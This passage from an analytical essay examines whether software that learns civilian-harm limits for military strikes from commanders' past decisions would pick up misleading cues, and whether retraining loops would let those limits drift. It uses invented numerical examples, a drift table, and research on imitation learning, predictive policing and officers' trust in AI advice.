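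Military paperwork contains many signs of decisions already made. Suppose a headquarters uses a short form for strikes that the commander has already agreed to by telephone, and a long form for the rest. Of 1,000 files, 700 are on the short form, with 665 approvals, and 300 are on the long form, with 60 approvals. A system that approves every short form and refuses every long one matches the commander in 905 of the 1,000 cases without using the expected deaths. If the ministry later adopts the short form for all strikes, the system will approve all of them.

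Testing on files the system hadn't seen wouldn't expose the fault, because the short form would predict approval in those files too. A model that relied on harm and advantage might match only 850 decisions, so a ministry that picked the more accurate model would pick the wrong one.

Including a column for the type of form can also distort a fitted weighting. Staff use the short form mostly when few civilians are at risk, so the column accounts for much of the variation in decisions that the formula would otherwise attribute to expected deaths. The weight on deaths shrinks, and commanders appear not to care about them. Leaving the column out is right here because the commander's decision influenced which form staff used. Leaving out intelligence quality was a mistake in the earlier example of crowded cities, since poor intelligence influenced the decision itself. An analyst may not be able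 to tell the direction of influence from the data alone, but can learn it from the staff who fill in the forms.

Repeated decisions bring a related danger. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* is the title of

 a 2020 paper on programs that learn to repeat the expert's previous action, which is usually a good guess because people seldom change course from one moment to the next. A commander who reviews the same target every morning may approve it twenty days running. A system that repeats yesterday's answer will be right on all of those days and wrong on the day a school reopens next door.

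### Recording beliefs and changing the conditions

The easiest remedy is to ask commanders to record the number of deaths they expect next to the official estimate. In the halved-estimate example, the first commander would write five and his colleague ten, so the analyst could tell them apart. A commander might copy the official figure to avoid signing a higher one, so occasional interviews would be a useful check.

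When decisions come in sequence, it would help to record how the commander sees the future. Cao and colleagues show that a person's choices, together with the value she places on each situation, fully determine the reward. Nobody can report such values directly, but the commander who waits could at least write down how likely she thinks the civilians are to leave, and whether she would be glad they left even if she never struck.

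Cao and colleagues prove that decisions made under the same reward in two sufficiently different settings determine that reward, apart from a constant that does not affect choices. If no single reward fits the decisions in both settings, either the commander's aims changed or the model is wrong.

The two commanders in the waiting example show why "sufficiently different" matters. When the chance of a clear strike after an hour falls from 50% to 10%, one commander waits about 40 times in 100 and the other about 23, so a hundred decisions would usually be enough to tell them apart. If the chance falls only to 45%, they wait about 66 and 64 times in 100, and the analyst would need thousands of decisions.

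Observing commanders in varied settings doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a person may have the same biases in every setting. If the register misses half the civilians in every city, the first commander's limit looks like ten in every city. The analyst could learn more from a change in the estimation method. If the headquarters corrected its estimates in June, the first commander's limit in accurate figures would fall from ten to five. His colleague's limit would stay at ten if she stopped doubling the estimates. The analyst would still have to check that nobody issued stricter orders in June.

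Deliberate changes can also expose causal confusion. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting situation to find misleading inputs and hide them from the imitator. The method worked on two simple simulated tasks, balancing a pole and moving a robot arm. In an exercise, organisers could assign the short and long forms at random, which would break the link between the form and the approval.

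Another approach records what the expert looks at. *GABRIL* (2025) uses human gaze during training to direct an imitating model towards the relevant parts of an image. Eye-tracking might show that a commander never looks at the form number, but it would be less useful for learning how he weighs the figures he does read, because he may study a casualty estimate closely and then disregard it.

### Asking commanders directly

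Questions can cover cases that the files don't contain. One answer to "Would you approve this strike if you knew that eight civilians would die?" distinguishes a limit of five from a limit of ten, which no number of halved files could do. Skalse and colleagues show that, in theory, enough comparisons between pairs of possible events would determine the reward for everything that can happen, provided that people's errors follow the assumed pattern. Slightly inconsistent answers are more useful than perfectly consistent ones, because the rate at which people change their minds shows how close two options are.

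Real answers would be less clear. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even the order of the questions can change what people report about their own values. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which systems that learned from preferences relied on the wrong features, even with many comparisons. If every invented strike with many deaths is also in a city, the answers can't show whether officers object to the deaths or to the city. *CIVIL* (2025) describes the same problem in a robot that always sees a cup beside a bowl and may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl.

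The questions should therefore separate facts that normally occur together. De Haan and colleagues offer an efficient way to choose them. They train a single program to imitate the expert under every possible assumption about which inputs matter, then ask the expert about the situations where its predictions differ most across those assumptions. A strike file with ten columns gives 1,024 combinations of inputs, but many would lead to the same predictions, and a few well-chosen files could eliminate most of the rest. A low-harm strike filed on the long form and a high-harm strike filed on the short form would quickly test the dependence on paperwork.

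Combining answers with real decisions is better than relying on either alone. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources reduce the ambiguity when each rules out weights the other allows, though they warn that most sources leave similar ambiguity if the setting never changes. An officer's answers can show what he thinks the limit should be, and his decisions show whether he keeps to it.

### Learning a limit instead of a reward

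An analyst could also learn only a constraint instead of a complete reward function. She would assume that commanders seek as much military advantage as they can within a limit on civilian harm, and use their decisions to infer that limit. This is closer to the legal test, which sets only an outer limit.

Suppose a commander rejects a plan with an advantage of 8 and nine expected deaths in favor of one with an advantage of 6 and four expected deaths. If he always picks the plan with the greatest advantage among those he considers proportionate, then his limit for this target lies between four and nine deaths. But he may have thought nine deaths were proportionate and still preferred to spare five people for a small loss of advantage, in which case the analyst would have mistaken his preference for a limit.

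The limit also has to rise with the importance of the target, so somebody must still find out how fast it rises, and that rate is the weighting. The halved estimates would double the learned limit, just as they doubled the tolerance for harm in the logistic model.

A constraint makes it easier to be cautious in cases the data don't settle. If a commander who knew the correct figures consistently approved strikes on one kind of target at up to five deaths and refused them at eight or more, the system could refer strikes forecast to cause six or seven deaths to an officer instead of choosing a cutoff between five and eight.

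## Would training on the past hold past practice in place?

Software trained on past decisions could repeat old mistakes or apply the values of one war to another. It could also stop commanders and lawyers from revising their idea of what is reasonable. Its limits might still change, because officers' responses to its recommendations would become training data for the next version.

### Old mistakes and old wars

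A commander who accepts too much civilian harm eventually moves to another post, and her successor may judge differently. If a ministry trains software on her past decisions and installs it in twenty headquarters, the software repeats her mistake in strikes she never saw, even after she retires. One correction could fix all twenty, but somebody would have to notice the mistake first. An audit that looks for decisions that differ from the rest would miss it, because every headquarters would be making the same mistake.

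Weights that suit one war can also be wrong for another. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks in June, warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. It cites a Reuters report from March 2026 that Ukraine had opened its battlefield data to allies' AI models. Such data may help a program recognise a tank in another country, but the amount of civilian harm that destroying the tank can justify depends on the war.

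Suppose the earlier invented weights come from a war against an invasion. The same officers later fight insurgents among people whose support their government needs, and their orders are stricter. They still accept three more deaths for each step of advantage, but their general readiness to approve strikes, b, falls from −1 to −3. For a target scored 3, the number of expected deaths at which they are equally likely to approve or reject a strike falls from 6.5 to 1.5. For a strike on such a target with five expected deaths, software trained on decisions from the first war predicts a 65% chance of approval, but the officers now approve only 20% of such strikes.

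An analyst could keep the trade-off and re-estimate b from decisions in the new war. That would take fewer files than starting again, but there would be no files on the first day of the war. She would also have to assume the trade-off had stayed the same.

A faster campaign could also kill more civilians even if the weighting stayed the same. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), by the law professors Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, reports that US Central Command claimed to be generating 1,000 targets an hour in the war with Iran. A staff that can prepare only 20 targets a day will probably choose the most valuable ones. If each strike has two expected civilian deaths, the daily total is 40. With AI, the same staff might prepare 400 targets a day with one expected civilian death each, or 400 in total. Every new strike could pass the old proportionality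 test, because the rule applies to each attack separately. The shortage of staff time had protected civilians, but a weighting learned from the old files wouldn't include it.

### A standard that changes

The standard of the reasonable commander depends partly on what trained officers consider reasonable, and their views change. Dorsey (2026), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, argues for a fuller understanding of civilian harm that includes mental harm, displacement and lost livelihoods. Some armed forces have begun to take this view. A model fitted to older files with no column for displacement would give it no weight, even if every officer now considered it important.

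Tobias Vestner, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, expects AI to change the standard more directly. In *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (2024), he argues that software needs fixed parameters where the law leaves room for judgement. He thinks statistical certainty will probably replace the judgement of a reasonable commander acting in good faith. For example, the law requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. To program this rule, a force would have to decide how much uncertainty counts as doubt, and Vestner suggests 80% confidence as a possible threshold. If the software's confidence figures were accurate, 200 of every 1,000 people it classed as targets with exactly 80% confidence would be civilians.

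Vestner expects these numbers to influence decisions made without AI too, since it is simpler for a force to use the same definitions everywhere. This would make learned weights harder to check. If officers already followed the software's parameters when deciding without it, those decisions would be less useful for detecting whether the software had changed how officers judge.

A ministry could raise the threshold from 80% to 90% in an afternoon, whereas amending a treaty takes years, so numbers aren't necessarily harder to change than words. The greater danger is that nobody feels responsible for the number. According to Vestner, AI forces states to clarify how they apply the law. But states that learned the weights from records of past decisions could skip that work and treat whatever the computer produced as their policy.

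### From Vietnam to AI

Dorsey traces the use of numbers in targeting to the Vietnam War. The American military's Hamlet Evaluation System used measures such as enemy presence and government control to track progress in the countryside. Its inputs were subjective and sometimes manipulated, so the results gave a poor picture of conditions there. The episode became an example of the "McNamara fallacy", the mistake of ignoring whatever is hard to measure, which is named after the US defence secretary Robert McNamara.

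The military also began to estimate collateral damage, at first mainly damage to infrastructure and later civilian deaths. After the attacks of September 2001, it expanded its use of software that modelled strike damage and tables that estimated how many people were likely to be nearby. Casualty thresholds added another number to the process. In Dorsey's view, AI speeds up this way of thinking and applies it to more decisions.

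She worries that commanders will rely too heavily on the first numbers they see. A commander who first sees a forecast of ten deaths may adjust too little when new information suggests twenty. Decisions about one strike also influence how staff plan the next, so the harm they consider acceptable may gradually rise.

This history shows that officials have relied on misleading numbers, but not that forces kill fewer civilians when they use fewer numbers. Damage estimates have probably saved lives by prompting planners to choose smaller bombs. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, accepts that AI tools can sometimes help prevent violations of the law. Measuring a gradual rise in accepted harm would require several years of files on similar targets, and no such series is public.

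In *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, Gunneflo and Noll (2023) argue that proportionality used to leave room for discretion within particular rules, but has become a "master norm" that changes other rules "by stealth" and helps new technologies gain acceptance as lawful. They think AI fits this reasoning especially well because both depend on weighing costs against benefits and turning the world into data.

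If they are right, the old files may already reflect a change in the law that nobody openly agreed to. A staff that mainly asks whether the expected harm is acceptable may spend less time looking for ways to avoid it. Dorsey makes a similar complaint and insists that precautions should come before the final weighing. A system trained only on harm, advantage and approval would learn how commanders weighed harm against advantage, but not whether they had first tried to reduce the harm.

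Dorsey and Moffett use "warification" to describe how warring parties put pressure on the law and distort its original purpose. They argue that people may question a judgement less when it comes from a system they consider neutral. They also contrast claims about AI's precision with reports of around 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran. That figure can't show whether AI increased civilian deaths, because they don't compare the campaign with a similar one fought without AI.

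### How a limit could drift

Human Rights Watch warns that civilian protection could drift "downward" as states accept less human judgement and treat probabilities as legal assessments. This could happen through retraining, for example, where software recommends a limit, officers follow or override it, and the ministry trains the next version on their decisions.

Suppose the software starts with a limit of ten expected deaths for a certain kind of target. In each round, 90% of decisions follow the limit and 10% exceed it by a fifth. The average is then

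0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 12 = 10.2.

If the ministry uses this average as the next limit, the limit rises by 2%. After ten such rounds it is 10 × 1.02¹⁰, or about 12.2, a rise of 22%. The table shows how other patterns of overrides or a different way of retraining would change the result.

| Officers' decisions and how the ministry retrains | Limit after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| 90% follow the limit, 10% exceed it by a fifth | 12.2 |
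| 90% follow it, 10% stop a fifth below it | 8.2 |
| 80% follow it, 10% exceed it by a fifth, 10% stop a fifth below | 10.0 |
| As in the row above, but half of the cautious decisions leave no file | 11.1 |
| 90% follow it, 10% always use their own limit of 12 | 11.3 |
| As in the top row, but the ministry retrains on all files, old and new | 10.4 |

If every officer followed the software, the limit would stay at ten forever. It drifts only when the recorded overrides tend in one direction. The drift could be an improvement if, for example, the original limit was twice what it should have been and officers' overrides were cautious. But at 2% a round, the limit would take about 34 rounds to halve.

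Missing files could make the limit drift upward even if officers were equally likely to override it in either direction. An officer who exceeds the limit approves a strike, which creates a record, but dropped targets often leave no file. In the table, losing half of the cautious decisions raises the limit by 11%.

Retraining on all the files slows the drift but also slows deliberate change. Suppose the original files and ten later sets of equal size all show a limit of ten. The government then orders commanders to stop at five, and they all obey. Software retrained only on the newest set would immediately recommend five, but software retrained on all twelve sets would recommend about 9.6.

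The loop also makes the software look better than it is. If officers follow the software's recommendations 90% of the time, their decisions will agree closely with the next version, partly because they saw the previous version's recommendations. Ministries could avoid this by having officers record their own limit before the software displays one, then training and testing the software only on the limits recorded this way.

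### The same loop in policing

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies a related loop in software that predicts where police will find crime. It represents a city with one officer and two districts as an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each district. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn from the urn determines which district the officer visits, and the ball goes back in. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. The mix of colours represents the software's estimate of how crime is divided between the districts.

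If the two districts have equal crime rates, the estimate settles on a share that depends on chance and the starting number of balls, so the software can't learn that the districts are equal. If an officer's chance of finding a crime is 10% in one district and 11% in the other, the software eventually sends almost every patrol to the second district. The officer correctly records every crime he finds, but he finds crimes only where the software sends him.

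Reports from residents weaken the loop because they come from both districts. If patrols were proportional to the crime rates, the district with the 10% rate would get 48% of them. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, it gets 46% if residents' reports and police discoveries have equal weight, but only 38% if the reports have a tenth of the total weight. Ensign and colleagues also propose a change to the input data that would remove the runaway loop and let the software learn the true crime rates.

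They built on work by Lum and Isaac, who in 2016 simulated the use of a commercial policing program against drug crime in Oakland, California. The program repeatedly sent police to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the estimated rate of drug crime.

Ensign and colleagues' remedy has no direct equivalent for proportionality. The closest equivalent to residents' reports would be strike decisions that officers make without seeing the software's recommendation. Those decisions could show how the software influences officers, but not what the correct limit is, because there is no true rate to recover as there is for crime.

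Their model fits the search for targets more closely. If software sends drones to a neighbourhood and they find targets there, files from that neighbourhood accumulate, and the software may then send more drones there. The archive would contain many decisions about that neighbourhood and few about places the drones rarely visited.

### Would officers follow the recommendations?

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested how future American officers respond to advice. In May 2025, they gave 236 West Point cadets up to ten seconds to identify an aircraft as their own side's or an enemy's. In most rounds, the cadets then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still being tested. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education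 from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

The cadets changed their answers less often, at 14% against 23% in the paper's summary tables and 6.5% against 11.6% in its main comparison. There, cadets switched 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. Whether the advice came from AI or a person made almost no difference, which is some evidence against Dorsey and Moffett's concern that people will treat software as more neutral.

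Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the public's. But the cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, so they had better reason to keep their first answers. The researchers also assigned correct and incorrect advice at random, so the advisers described as extensively tested were no more likely to be right than the others, although the cadets could not have known this.

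That sensitivity to testing could be a problem for learned weights. Extensive testing can show that software matches past commanders, but an officer might take the results as proof that the software's limit is lawful. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people were more likely to over-rely on automation when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has agreed with the software on hundreds of easy strikes may check it less carefully on a hard one.

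Evidence from actual wars is disputed. Human Rights Watch cites +972 Magazine's report that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person whom a system called Lavender had nominated as a target. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the system reflected the levels of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Both accounts concern whether someone was a lawful target, so neither shows how officers would respond to a recommended limit on civilian deaths.

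Ignoring software can be dangerous too. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected the identification.

Researchers could adapt the experiment proposed earlier for legal advisers. They would give officers the same strike file, with a recommended limit of either ten or twenty deaths, and ask each officer to set a limit. If the officers' limits moved most of the way with the recommendation, their overrides would probably rise along with the software's recommendations, as in the top row of the table. If their limits hardly moved, the officers would be relying on their own standards, and any drift would eventually stop at the limits they set.

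### What fixed weights could do better

A government under attack may want to loosen its limits within days. A weighting agreed in peacetime could make that harder, which would be useful if the peacetime standard was sound. For this to work, the ministry would have to turn off automatic retraining and prevent the command that wants to strike from changing the weights. Otherwise a general could loosen the limit in every headquarters by evening by changing one number, much faster than by persuading a hundred officers.

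The ministry could require a minister to approve any loosening, give an independent inspector the reasons, and let the change expire after thirty days unless the minister renews it. Officers could still refuse a strike that the software rated as acceptable.

A written weighting also makes practice visible, so people can dispute it. Vestner thinks that allies who share how they apply the law could develop common standards, though he notes that states may prefer to keep their freedom of action.

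The weighting is visible only if people can read it and someone outside the command sees it. A system that only copies decisions doesn't provide a readable weighting. Publishing the limits during a war could help an enemy exploit them, but a parliamentary committee with security clearance could review them then, and the government could publish them afterwards. Human Rights Watch calls for transparency, auditing and reviews after attacks, and for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until safeguards are in place.

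The other main benefit is consistency. If one colonel accepts up to four expected deaths and another accepts up to twelve, whether a strike with eight goes ahead depends on who is on duty. People living near similar targets should not face different risks for that reason. A shared weighting would treat similar strikes alike, but only if the file contained every important difference between them, which Woodcock doubts is possible. Officers would therefore need the authority to depart from the weighting, and would need to record why they did. The weighting would also need regular review, because a mistake in it would affect every headquarters instead of one colonel's sector.

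A ministry could get all these benefits by choosing a weighting and writing it down, rather than learning it from past decisions. Analysts could still use old files to work out what commanders had accepted, and officials could then decide whether to keep that limit or change it. They would have to give reasons for their choice, and a later government could reopen it.

If the ministry did retrain the software, it could record in each file which version the officer had used. It should test every new version on the same set of files and compare the results with those of both the previous version and the original. A 2% rise from 10 to 10.2 deaths may look too small to question, but after ten such rises the comparison with the original would show an increase from 10 to 12.2.
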